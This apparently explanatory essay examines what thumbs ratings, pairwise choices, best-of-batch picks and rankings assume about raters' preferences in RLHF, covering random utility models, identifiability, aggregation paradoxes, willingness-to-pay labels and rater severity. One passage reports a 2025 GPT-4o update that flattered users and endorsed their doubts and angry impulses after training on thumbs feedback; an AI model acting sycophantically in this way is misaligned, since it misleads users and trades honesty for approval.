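# What Approvals, Choices and Rankings Assume About a Rater's Preferences

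## How a rater's label is turned into a score

Developers of AI chatbots collect human judgments of what their models write. The person who judges is a *rater*, who may be a paid annotator or a user who clicks a button. The text being judged is a *response*, and what the rater reports about it is a *label*. Developers use labels to train a model toward responses that people prefer, and to find out which of two models people prefer. Both uses need a numerical score, but raters usually click, choose or sort rather than give one. Turning their labels into scores requires assumptions about how raters decide on a label, and those assumptions depend on what the rater was asked.

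A *feedback format* is the kind of question a rater answers, together with the labels it allows. Four formats supply most of the data. A rater might click the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's recipe, pick the better of two drafts of an email, mark the best of four summaries of a news article, or rank those four summaries from best to worst.

Developers usually use labels to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the method in statistical terms and gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of several language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The developer uses many such pairs to train a *reward model*,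 often a language model adapted to output a single number, until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number. The chatbot then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because a chatbot that drifts too far can learn to produce responses that score highly only because of the reward model's mistakes.

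The arithmetic for comparing whole models is much the same as for comparing single responses, and thumbs data can be used for both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes thumbs data as a reward signal in training. It also lists thumbs data, along with side-by-side preferences, as one of the measures the company used when testing new models on a small number of users.

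### Utility plus noise

All these labels reflect a *latent utility*, an unobserved number for how good a response is to a rater. Raters don't always answer the same question the same way, as they would if they simply reported which utility was higher. The standard models account for this inconsistency.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone (1927) considered people comparing weights, handwriting samples or children's drawings. He proposed that a specimen's perceived excellence varies a little each time a judge looks at it, and that the judge prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment. Specimens of very different quality almost always come out in the same order, while close ones often swap places, so how often they swap measures how far apart they are. In Thurstone's simplest case, where perceptions of every specimen fluctuate equally and independently,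 a judge who prefers one specimen 76 percent of the time places the two about one standard deviation of that fluctuation apart. At 98 percent, the gap is about 2.9 standard deviations.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at a similar model by studying choice. He gave each option a positive weight and made the chance of choosing it equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. The economist Daniel McFadden applied these ideas to travel. In Access Magazine, he describes using them to forecast ridership on San Francisco's BART rail system before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and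 how many would take the bus. A reward model may likewise predict labels well even though its utilities are wrong.

The general form is a *random utility model*, in which each response has a fixed utility, each judgment adds random noise to it, and the rater picks the response with the highest sum. The formula doesn't specify where the noise comes from. Thurstone attributed it to variation in a single judge's perception. McFadden was considering a population of travelers with settled but different tastes, so the apparent randomness came from not knowing which traveler was choosing.

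### One scale, four labels

In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) separate the noisy utilities from the "feedback filter", their term for the rule that converts those utilities into a label. They study one filter that reports the whole order and another that reports only the winner. Covering the other two formats only requires defining a filter for each.

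In this example, four responses, A, B, C and D, have utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0. On one occasion, noise makes a rater perceive them as 2.2, 2.6, 1.1 and −0.3. The rater's *threshold*, the utility above which a response gets a thumbs up, is 1.5.

| Format | Response rule | Label on this occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs up if the perceived utility exceeds the threshold | A and B up, C and D down |
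| Better of two (A or B) | Choose the higher perceived utility | B |
| Best of the batch | Choose the highest perceived utility | B |
| Full ranking | Sort by perceived utility | B, A, C, D |

Noise has put B ahead of A, and this mistake appears in three of the four labels. It doesn't appear in the thumbs because they don't compare A with B. A ranking of all four responses contains the best pick and all six pairwise comparisons, but unlike the thumbs, it doesn't show whether the rater approves of any of the responses. A rater who finds all four dreadful can give the same ranking as one who finds them all excellent.

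The table also makes the big assumption that the utilities stay the same when the question changes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites classic experiments on preference reversal, in which people chose one option over another and then gave the rejected option the higher numerical rating. If raters of chatbots do the same, no single scale underlies the different formats, and a developer who pools thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with comparisons is averaging two different quantities.

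### Every label as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a scheme that stretches well beyond these four formats. They were writing about robots that learn from people who compare the robot's movements, correct them or switch the machine off. Their proposal is to treat each such act as a choice from a set of options. The analyst supplies the option set, meaning everything the person could have done instead, and a *grounding*, which matches each option to some behavior of the robot (for a chatbot, a response). The chance of choosing option c is then

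P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set

where r(c) is the reward, or utility, of the behavior that c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random; as β grows, the best option wins almost every time. This is Luce's rule with exp(β · r) as the weight. It is also a random utility model with one particular shape of noise.

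A comparison is easy to treat as a choice from a set of options. The options are the two responses, and each represents only itself. A pick from a batch works the same way, with a larger set. A ranking can be treated as a series of picks, each from the responses that remain, as in the Plackett-Luce model.

A thumbs down is awkward to model because it is not a response and has no utility of its own. Jeon and colleagues let the thumbs up stand for the behavior the person saw and the thumbs down for the behavior the person expected. They rely on experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how it did relative to their expectations. A thumbs up is then treated as a choice of the response shown over the expected one, which was never shown, and the expected response's utility serves as the threshold. With β = 1, a response with utility 2 gets a thumbs up 88 percent of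 the time from a rater who expected a response with utility 0, and 50 percent of the time from a rater who expected one with utility 2.

To fit a thumbs up or down into the scheme, an analyst has to assume that the rater judged the response against some expectation, and that the utility of that expectation can be estimated or treated as constant. Nobody records any of this. Users who have grown used to better chatbots presumably expect more, so the same response would get fewer thumbs up even though its utility hadn't changed. The option set is also doubtful, because users can click neither button and a model with only two options leaves that out. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst may get an implicit option set wrong and infer a worse reward as a result, and they do not expect the scheme to cover every kind of feedback. The scheme seems most useful for making the analyst write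 down what the rater was choosing between.

### What unlimited data would settle

Adding 5 to every utility in the example makes A, B, C and D worth 8, 7, 6 and 5. With the same noise, the rater still prefers B to A, picks B from the batch and gives the same ranking, so no number of comparisons would reveal the change. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when unlimited data of a given kind would fix it uniquely, provided the model is true. Comparisons identify the differences between utilities but not their absolute level, as Liu and colleagues note for reward models.

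Thumbs can at most show where a response lies relative to the threshold, which is as invisible as the utilities. Adding 5 to every utility would put all four responses above the threshold of 1.5, but raising the threshold by 5 as well would restore the old labels. The unit of the scale is also undetermined, because doubling every utility, the threshold and the noise changes no label of any kind. Thurstone dealt with both problems by convention, taking one specimen as the zero point and the spread of its perceived values as the unit.

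Once a convention has fixed the zero and the unit, the remaining question is how much the differences between scores mean. *Ordinal* information is which response is better, and *cardinal* information is how much better it is. A single comparison is purely ordinal. The cardinal information comes from how often raters reverse themselves or each other. A perfectly consistent rater therefore reveals less about the size of a difference than an erratic one, because a rater who always prefers A shows only that A is better.

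Converting frequencies into distances also requires assuming a shape for the noise. Under the normal noise of Thurstone's simplest case, the utility gap behind a 98 percent preference is 2.9 times the gap behind a 76 percent preference. The same labels give a ratio of 3.4 under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual choice for pairs of responses, which makes the chance of preference a logistic function of the utility difference. With three or more responses, the assumed shape can be partly tested, because the gaps from A to B and from B to C must add up to the gap from A to C.

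Developers often have no frequencies to convert, because many pairs of responses get only one label. The reward model has to infer from similar pairs how often one response would be chosen over the other. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, cautions that the standard training objectives may not recover the true probabilities when each example is unique and has a single yes-or-no label. The size of the differences between scores learned from such data deserves less trust than the order of the scores.

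### When raters disagree

Suppose raters split evenly between two responses. Two older fields read that split in different ways.

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, assumes an underlying trait and attributes disagreement about it to error or to differences between raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one psychometric tool, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale. In this model, the log-odds that a rater gives a summary one mark rather than the mark below it equal the summary's quality minus three terms: the rater's severity, the difficulty of scoring well on that aspect of quality, and a threshold for that step of the scale. A low mark therefore counts less against the summary if it comes from a harsh rater than if it comes from a lenient one. Such differences between raters can be large.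 *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) broke down the disagreement in a dataset where people label how two sentences relate, and found that stable habits of individual annotators contributed a good deal to it, in addition to the shared difficulty of the items.

In social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, the split means that half the raters want one thing and half want another, and there is no true score for the average to approach. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports this field's view that combining preferences is a normative choice rather than a neutral step. An analyst who follows psychometrics subtracts a rater's severity as a nuisance, but a social choice theorist may count that severity as the rater's vote.

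Standard RLHF takes the psychometric side by default. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons implicitly treats varied feedback as noisy estimates of a single true preference. Thurstone had already recognized in 1927 that this assumption could fail for a group. His law of comparative judgment described one observer, and he thought it safe to extend it to a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimen being judged.

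Anonymous forced choices cannot show which reading of the labels is right, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. An even split could arise because every rater chose at random, because half the raters firmly preferred each response, or because everyone thought the two equally good and the form allowed no ties. Asking the same rater twice distinguishes firm preferences from random choices, since a rater with a firm preference always repeats her answer, while one who chooses at random changes it half the time. Comparing different raters does not, because they disagree half the time in either case. Letting raters abstain reveals the hidden ties. The results rest on proofs and synthetic data, and they assume that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, given her views, so a rater who remembers her first answer will look more settled than she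 is.

Raters can keep disagreeing even when their values don't conflict. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass any consistency test, and a clearer question would resolve their disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some labels express no preference at all. In their experiments on PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Deciding which labels count as preferences can therefore change many verdicts, though this doesn't prove that the resulting verdicts are more correct, since inconsistent annotators may also hold different views.

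### Three questions for every format

Anyone who chooses a format, or inherits a dataset made with one, needs to know three things. The first is which preference model the format requires, meaning what must be true of the raters' utilities, their noise and the options they had in mind. The second is what unlimited labels could recover under that model, and what they could not determine. The third is what skews the labels, meaning what creates a systematic gap between labels and preferences, whether the rater, the question or the model being judged causes it.

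Answering one of these questions well does not help with the others. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained partly on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that the thumbs ratings had probably made matters worse because user feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses. The update had done well in tests with a small number of users, which relied on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users reward agreement, collecting more of their ratings measures that preference more precisely but does not correct for it.

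## Deciding what the feedback must reveal

Developers usually need to know only enough about raters' utilities to make a particular decision, such as which draft to show a user or which model to release. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare kinds of data on this basis. If every reward function that would fit unlimited data of one kind leads to the same decision, the ambiguity about which one is correct is harmless. Otherwise the developer needs another kind of data.

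For chatbots, most decisions depend on one of four targets.

| Target | A decision that needs it | Changes to the utilities that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Order among responses to one prompt | Which of several drafts to show | Any change that keeps the order |
| Size of the differences | Whether to risk a bold answer | Adding a constant to all of them, or changing the unit |
| Whether a response is good enough | Whether to show any draft at all | Any change that keeps each response on its side of the threshold |
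| Average utility across prompts or people | Which model to release | Adding a constant for one prompt or person, or changing the unit for everything at once |

### What each decision needs

A correct ranking of responses is enough for *best-of-N sampling*, in which a chatbot writes N responses and a reward model selects the one to show. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for this, whatever scores it assigns.

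When outcomes are uncertain, the best choice can depend on how much better one outcome is than another. *ResponseRank* gives the example of a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic. Suppose a chatbot can give a bold answer with a 90 percent chance of being right, or a vague answer that is never wrong. If a right bold answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the bold answer is worth 0.9 on average. The chatbot should then be bold if the vague answer is worth 0.8, but vague if it is worth 0.95. In both cases a rater would rank the right bold answer first, the vague answer second and the wrong bold answer last, so the ranking alone can't determine which answer the chatbot should give.

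RLHF training also depends on differences, though more loosely. The further a response's score is above the average, the harder training pushes a chatbot toward that response, so progress is slow when scores are close together. Razin and colleagues tested this with a reward function they treated as the truth. They brought the scores of typical responses closer together without changing their order, then trained a small language model on those scores. The model improved more slowly than it did with less accurate reward models, which ranked only 59 to 66 percent of its own response pairs correctly. Fast training therefore requires large differences, but not necessarily correct ones. Early in training, a flawed reward model even worked better than the true reward, although prolonged training on a flawed one can make responses worse.

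None of this establishes whether a response is good enough, since the best of several drafts may still be bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject every response. The log-odds of choosing a response over rejecting them all give its utility relative to a threshold, which can vary with the prompt. A customer-service chatbot could use this score to pass a query to a person instead of sending the least bad reply. In their experiments, withholding responses below a calibrated cutoff let through 70 percent fewer unacceptable ones than ordinary best-of-N sampling. An existing dataset may have had such labels removed, so it helps to check. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public set of comparisons, could say that neither response was valid, but its makers dropped those cases before training.

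A developer choosing which of two models to release needs to compare their average utility, because each model will do better on some prompts and please some people more. This comparison requires a common unit, since doubling the utilities on medical prompts alone would give those prompts twice the influence. It doesn't require a common zero point, because adding 5 to the utility of every response to one prompt raises both models' averages equally.

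### One hundred raters and three winners

Suppose 100 raters judge three responses to one prompt. They make no mistakes, and their utilities are all on one scale.

| Number of raters | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 25 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

If the developer asks for the best of the three, A wins with 40 picks, against 35 for C and 25 for B.

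Comparing the options in pairs makes B the winner. B beats A by 60 to 40, because everyone except A's 40 supporters prefers B to A. B also beats C by 65 to 35, because A's supporters rank B second. A won the best-of-three vote but loses both of its paired comparisons, since C also beats it by 60 to 40.

If raters give a thumbs up to anything worth more than 5, C wins with 60 approvals, against 40 for A and 25 for B. If the threshold is 2, B wins with 100 approvals, while C stays at 60 and A at 40. The raters value the responses the same in both cases, and only their standard for approval has changed.

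A has the highest mean utility, at (40 × 10 + 35 × 0 + 25 × 1) ÷ 100 = 4.25. B's mean is 4.00 and C's is 3.95.

| Question or measure | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three (picks) | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |
| Pairs (contests won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Thumbs up, threshold 5 | 40 | 25 | 60 | C |
| Thumbs up, threshold 2 | 40 | 100 | 60 | B |
| Mean utility | 4.25 | 4.00 | 3.95 | A |
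| Mean utility if A's supporters value it at 8 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 3.95 | B |

Every label in the example is truthful, so collecting more of them would only confirm the disagreement. The developer has to decide whether to look for the most common favorite, the response that a majority prefers to each rival, the one that satisfies the most people, or the one with the highest average.

The table's last row shows why the labels, even together, can't tell a developer whether A or B has the higher mean. If A's 40 supporters value it at 8 instead of 10, its mean falls to 3.45, below B's. Yet those raters still rank A first, B second and C third, and A still clears both thresholds. Every pick, comparison and thumbs-up or thumbs-down therefore stays the same, as would a full ranking from every rater.

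*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with opinion surveys. Two public policies might each get 60 percent approval even though opinions cluster at the extremes for one and near the middle for the other. A finer scale would show that difference. It could also detect the drop from 10 to 8, provided raters used its numbers the same way.

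### Why comparisons can select the wrong model

Averages cause problems even when only one person's preferences count. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a developer who wants the model she most prefers. They prove that no algorithm limited to ordinal comparisons of responses can find that model for every possible preference and every set of models to choose from, however many comparisons it receives.

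The proof needs only two models and two prompts. One prompt asks about the dose of a drug, and the other asks for a cover letter. Model 1 gives the better answer about the dose, and Model 2 writes the better letter. Two developers agree on both judgments, but one cares more about the dose and prefers Model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the letter and prefers Model 2. Their comparisons are identical, so an algorithm that receives only the comparisons must give both developers the same model, which will be wrong for one of them.

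The theorem doesn't show how often this happens. If one model is better on every prompt, comparisons are enough to select it. To see whether training involves such trade-offs in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 comparisons through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall fit improved, but 27 percent of the comparisons fit worse at the end than at the start. Training evidently improves results on some prompts at the expense of others, though this result doesn't show that it makes the wrong trade-offs.

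Noisy labels may not offer a way around the theorem, which takes each label as a fixed fact about which response is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often raters choose one response over another measures the size of the difference between them, but Whitfill and Slocum doubt that it measures importance. People will almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. The model would treat these as improvements of about the same size.

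Large differences are hard to measure this way even if the model is correct. With logistic noise, one of A's supporters in the example would choose A over B 99.9 percent of the time if A were worth 10, and 99.3 percent of the time if it were worth 8. The developer would need hundreds of answers about the same pair to tell these rates apart.

A better way around the theorem is to ask raters to compare improvements. In the two-prompt case, the developer could say whether the better dose or the better letter matters more. *ResponseRank* notes that ranking comparisons by strength of preference can, under reasonable assumptions, determine the utilities apart from their zero and unit. So the theorem applies to comparisons between responses to the same prompt, not to every question with an ordinal answer. A developer could also ask people which model they prefer overall, but Whitfill and Slocum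 suspect that a labeler might need weeks to decide.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's own solution is to ask for a price. A labeler says which of two responses is better, then states her *willingness to pay*, the most she would spend to get the better one instead of the worse. The developer fits a reward model r by minimizing the sum, over all pairs, of

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

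where x is the prompt, y the worse response, y′ the better one and w the stated payment. If payments measure utility differences on one scale, unlimited data of this kind will always lead to the most preferred model.

Five labelers, some undergraduates and some freelancers with experience of similar work, gave over 25,000 judgments. The pairs came from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Labelers reported that stating a payment made each judgment take roughly 6 to 10 percent longer. One labeler put a value of 6.34 on getting a real answer about data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message. In another comparison, getting a somewhat more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth 0.13.

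These values are plausible, but the dataset has weaknesses. Some labels are not in money, because labelers sometimes valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1. On a small separate set, agreement between labelers was only about 67 percent, even though they earned bonuses for agreeing.

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments and another on the comparisons alone, then used both to predict payments for new pairs. The model trained on payments had a 55.92 percent lower squared error, so the payments contain a learnable pattern that Bradley-Terry scores largely miss. But this doesn't show that the pattern reflects value, and the test favors the model trained to predict payments. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution isn't logistic. That argument is weak because the logistic curve in Bradley-Terry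 describes noise in judgments of a single pair, not how utility differences vary from one pair to the next.

Three training experiments compared DPO with a version that uses payments. In one, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. The payment method favored the right model in 90 percent of 401 cases, against 83 percent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment method was right 92 percent of the time and DPO 33 percent, with ties counted as correct for both. This is the most direct evidence that payments help, but Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising, which may exaggerate the gap.

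Another experiment replaced people with a reward model. Training on the exact differences between its scores produced an average reward 50 percent higher than training on only the direction of each difference. This result indicates how valuable accurate cardinal labels could be, but the experiment did not test whether people can supply them.

The remaining experiment used the human payments to train a chatbot in the usual way. On new pairs, the payment method favored the labelers' preferred response 51.6 percent of the time and DPO 51.1 percent, neither much better than chance. Weighting the pairs by payment raised these figures to 56.7 percent for the payment method and 52.8 percent for DPO. On style, the payment method scored 55.6 percent and DPO 66.7 percent, as one would expect if the payment method had concentrated on more important improvements. The payment method also beat GPT-4 5.9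 percent of the time on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 3.8 percent for DPO. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the training settings. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, the payment-weighted lead grew from about 4 percentage points to 28.

### What a stated payment measures

The labelers never had to pay, but Whitfill and Slocum cite *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) as evidence that stated and actual payments are not very different. Across 83 results from 28 studies, the median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, but a few very large overstatements raised the mean to 2.60. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) found an average overstatement of 21 percent.

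Both analyses found that people overstate payments by a larger percentage when the good is worth more. This can change which model a developer selects, whereas overstating every payment by the same percentage would only change the unit. Murphy and colleagues' simplest model predicts almost no overstatement at a stated $10 and a factor of two at $32.50. Suppose a developer can make either one improvement that labelers say is worth $32.50 or three that they say are worth $10 each. The stated payments favor the single large improvement, by $32.50 to $30, but the predicted actual payments favor the three small ones, by about $30 to $16. This problem may be minor if better chatbot responses are worth only a few dollars each.

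Adding payments for separate improvements assumes that people would pay the same total for them as a package. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, asked people to value a package of water improvements and also its parts. The payments for the parts did not add up to the payment for the whole. That result is sensitive to how the analyst estimates payments from the survey answers, so it deserves limited weight. A developer could run the same check on chatbots by asking people what two fixes are worth separately and together.

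Whitfill and Slocum also assume that utility is *quasi-linear* in money, meaning that an extra dollar adds the same utility however much money a person has and whichever response she gets. This implies that, even for small sums, a person would demand exactly as much to give up the better response as she would pay to obtain it. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found that people demand 3.28 times what they would pay, on average. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods, which chatbot responses arguably resemble, but the use of hypothetical questions did not fully explain it. A labeler's stated payment may therefore depend on which response she regards as already hers.

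Comparing payments between people also requires assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Governments often assume otherwise. In a technical paper on weighting benefits by income, the UK Department for Transport gives an example in which an extra £1 is worth twice as much to someone earning £20,000 a year as to someone earning £40,000. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) also finds limited justification for treating monetary measures of utility as comparable between people.

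Whitfill and Slocum's theory avoids this difficulty because it concerns one developer's preferences, but their data come from five people. They divide each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation to put the labelers on a common scale. They justify this with a proof that two reward functions r₁ and r₂ favor the same models exactly when r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a greater than zero. In this equation, b can vary by prompt, but a must be the same for every prompt. Each labeler judged different pairs, so dividing by five different numbers changes how much some prompts count relative to others. For example, a labeler who received the prompts with the highest stakes would have no more influence than one who received trivia.

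Using the payments without rescaling them would be no safer, since a rich or free-spending labeler would then count for more. The choice of scale can change which option wins. In the example of 100 raters, dividing each rater's utilities by their standard deviation gives means of 1.05 for A, 1.32 for B and 1.43 for C, which moves A from first place to last.

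## Thumbs up or down on a single response

A thumbs up or down shows how one response measures up to the rater's own standard. If the response has utility u and the rater has threshold t, the usual model is

P(thumbs up) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(u − t)))

This is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, with the threshold in place of a rival response. A response one unit above the threshold gets a thumbs up 73 percent of the time. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses nearly the same model, but with normal noise. Its noise term combines the rater's error in judging the response with uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

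With unlimited thumbs up or down ratings, we could identify u − t, a response's utility minus the threshold. If every rater uses the same threshold for every prompt, these ratings put responses to different prompts on one scale, which comparisons within each prompt can't do. In the example below, the threshold is 0.

| Prompt | Utilities of two responses | How often raters prefer the better one | How often each gets a thumbs up |
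|---|---|---|---|
| Write a cover letter | 3 and 2 | 73% | 95% and 88% |
| Fix a program | −1 and −2 | 73% | 27% and 12% |

The comparisons look the same for both prompts, but the thumbs show that the chatbot writes good letters and bad code. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *KTO*. Adding a different constant to each prompt's utilities can change how people value the responses relative to a fixed reference point, but comparisons within a prompt can't detect the change.

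The advantage disappears if the threshold for approval changes with the prompt. Programmers may be harder to please than job applicants, or users may forgive a weak answer to a hard question. A thumbs up or down then measures quality relative to what people expect for each prompt, so a low approval rate for code could mean bad code or demanding programmers.

### Telling a strict rater from a bad response

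Psychometricians have long faced this problem with exams, where a low score could mean a weak student or a hard test. In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The threshold model has the same form, with the response as the student and the rater as the question, so a strict rater is like a hard question. The Rasch model belongs to a wider family called *item response theory*. Some models in this family also allow for lucky guesses or for questions that separate strong students from weak ones more sharply.

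Separating utilities from thresholds requires different raters to judge some of the same responses. Suppose one group of raters judges only one set of responses, and another group judges only a second set. Adding 3 to every utility in the second set and every threshold in the second group changes no predicted label, so no amount of this data can show which set is better.

*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) describes the same difficulty in a clinical exam for British physicians. Examiners who work together at one center can be ranked by strictness, because two of them watch each candidate at the same time and mark independently. But they can't be compared with examiners at another center unless someone who examines at both centers links the two groups. One link is a bare minimum, since the accuracy of such links depends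 heavily on how many raters and tasks the tests share (Uto, 2020, *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*).

The overlap can still be sparse. In *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove that when questions are assigned to people at random, the estimates converge on the true values as the numbers of people and questions both grow, even if each person answers only a small fraction of the questions. With 1,000 raters and 1,000 responses, the required number of labels per rater is about seven times an unspecified constant. If only one of these numbers grows, however, estimating all the utilities and thresholds together can leave an error that more data doesn't remove.

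One way around this is to eliminate the thresholds. Suppose the same rater judges responses A and B, and gives exactly one of them a thumbs up. The odds that it was A are

exp(u_A − t) ÷ exp(u_B − t) = exp(u_A − u_B)

The threshold cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry model. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) uses this kind of pairing to estimate the difficulty of questions from sparse data. Applied to thumbs, the method would discard every pair in which both responses got the same label. It would also lose the absolute level, which was the reason to prefer thumbs to comparisons.

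Data from a public chatbot rarely allow any of this. Each user writes her own prompts and usually rates responses that nobody else sees. A reward model can create indirect overlap by giving similar scores to similar responses, but the analyst must trust the model's measure of similarity.

### When the worse response scores higher

Suppose response A has utility 1 and response B has utility 0. A strict rater has threshold 1, and a lenient rater has threshold −1.

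| Chance of a thumbs up | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (utility 1) | 50% | 88% | 69% |
| Response B (utility 0) | 27% | 73% | 50% |

Both raters are more likely to approve of A than of B. But if only the strict rater sees A and only the lenient rater sees B, A gets a thumbs up 50 percent of the time and B 73 percent. An analyst who assumes that both raters have threshold 0 would conclude that A has utility 0 and B has utility 1, ranking them in the wrong order. Collecting more labels in the same way would make the analyst more confident in that wrong ranking.

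This could easily happen when a developer compares a free model with a better one for paying subscribers. If the subscribers expect more from their model, their ratings could make it look worse than the free one.

Assigning responses to raters at random restores the correct order, with A at 69 percent and B at 50 percent. The estimated gap is still too small, 0.8 instead of 1, because averaging over different thresholds flattens the curve.

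A simulation by Goldberger and Rudi also suggests that random differences between raters do limited harm. Their algorithm uses thumbs and comparisons to select the best few items from a pool, and assumes that everyone has the same threshold. When half the raters had a higher threshold than assumed and half a lower one, the algorithm did about as well as one with correct assumptions. When everyone's threshold was lower than assumed, the utility lost through wrong selections was 27 percent higher in a pool of 80 items and 22 percent in a pool of 160. The comparisons may have limited the harm in both cases.

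Raters can differ widely in strictness. *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model* analyzes a survey in which 55 raters judged six candidates for chief resident, a senior post for trainee doctors. The raters' severity ranged from −2.17 to 2.26 on the logistic scale. If chatbot raters differed as much, the most lenient would give a response with utility 0 a thumbs up 90 percent of the time, and the most severe would do so 9 percent of the time.

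In the physicians' exam, McManus and colleagues attributed about 12 percent of the variation in marks to differences in examiners' strictness and 87 percent to differences between candidates. Adjusting for strictness would have changed the result for about 4 percent of candidates. That share is small, but each candidate received 14 marks from ten examiners, whereas a chatbot response often gets a single thumbs up or down.

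Replacing people with language models can also change the threshold. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed several language models on a scale fitted to people's ratings of hate speech. Every model was less severe than the median person, and models from the same company sometimes differed widely.

### Moving thresholds and automatic approval

A rater's threshold can also change over time, for example as she gets used to better chatbots. If a new model raises utility by one unit and raters' thresholds rise by the same amount, the approval rate doesn't change. Without a test for drifting thresholds, a developer could wrongly conclude that the new model is no better than the old one.

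Thresholds may move within a single session too. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that raters give too much weight to the outputs they judged most recently. In the physicians' exam, McManus and colleagues found that more experienced examiners were stricter, but also that an examiner's strictness seemed reliable over time. Stricter examiners may therefore be more likely to keep examining, rather than examiners growing stricter with experience.

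Raters may also change their thresholds from task to task because they were told to. Before the exam, examiners were instructed to assess how difficult each patient's symptoms were and to mark accordingly. A developer who tells annotators to "allow for the difficulty of the question" is asking for the same adjustment, which makes approval rates hard to compare across prompts.

*Response styles* are habits of answering that have little to do with what the rater is judging. One of them is *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree or approve regardless of the content. In the chief resident survey, five of the 55 raters gave every candidate the top mark on every question they answered, so their ratings provide no information about which candidate is better.

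Partial acquiescence is harder to spot, and it differs from having a low threshold. Suppose a rater automatically gives a thumbs up 30 percent of the time and otherwise follows the threshold model with threshold 0. She approves of a response with utility 0 about 65 percent of the time, and of a very bad one with utility −5 about 30 percent of the time. An analyst who ignores the habit would estimate that these responses are 1.4 units apart instead of 5. Exam models that allow for lucky guesses could correct this, but only with enough labels on very bad responses to estimate how often the rater approves automatically.

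### Who clicks at all

Unlike annotators, who label whatever a developer gives them, users choose whether to click. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that users often give explicit feedback on less than a few percent of interactions, and that dissatisfied users are more likely to give it.

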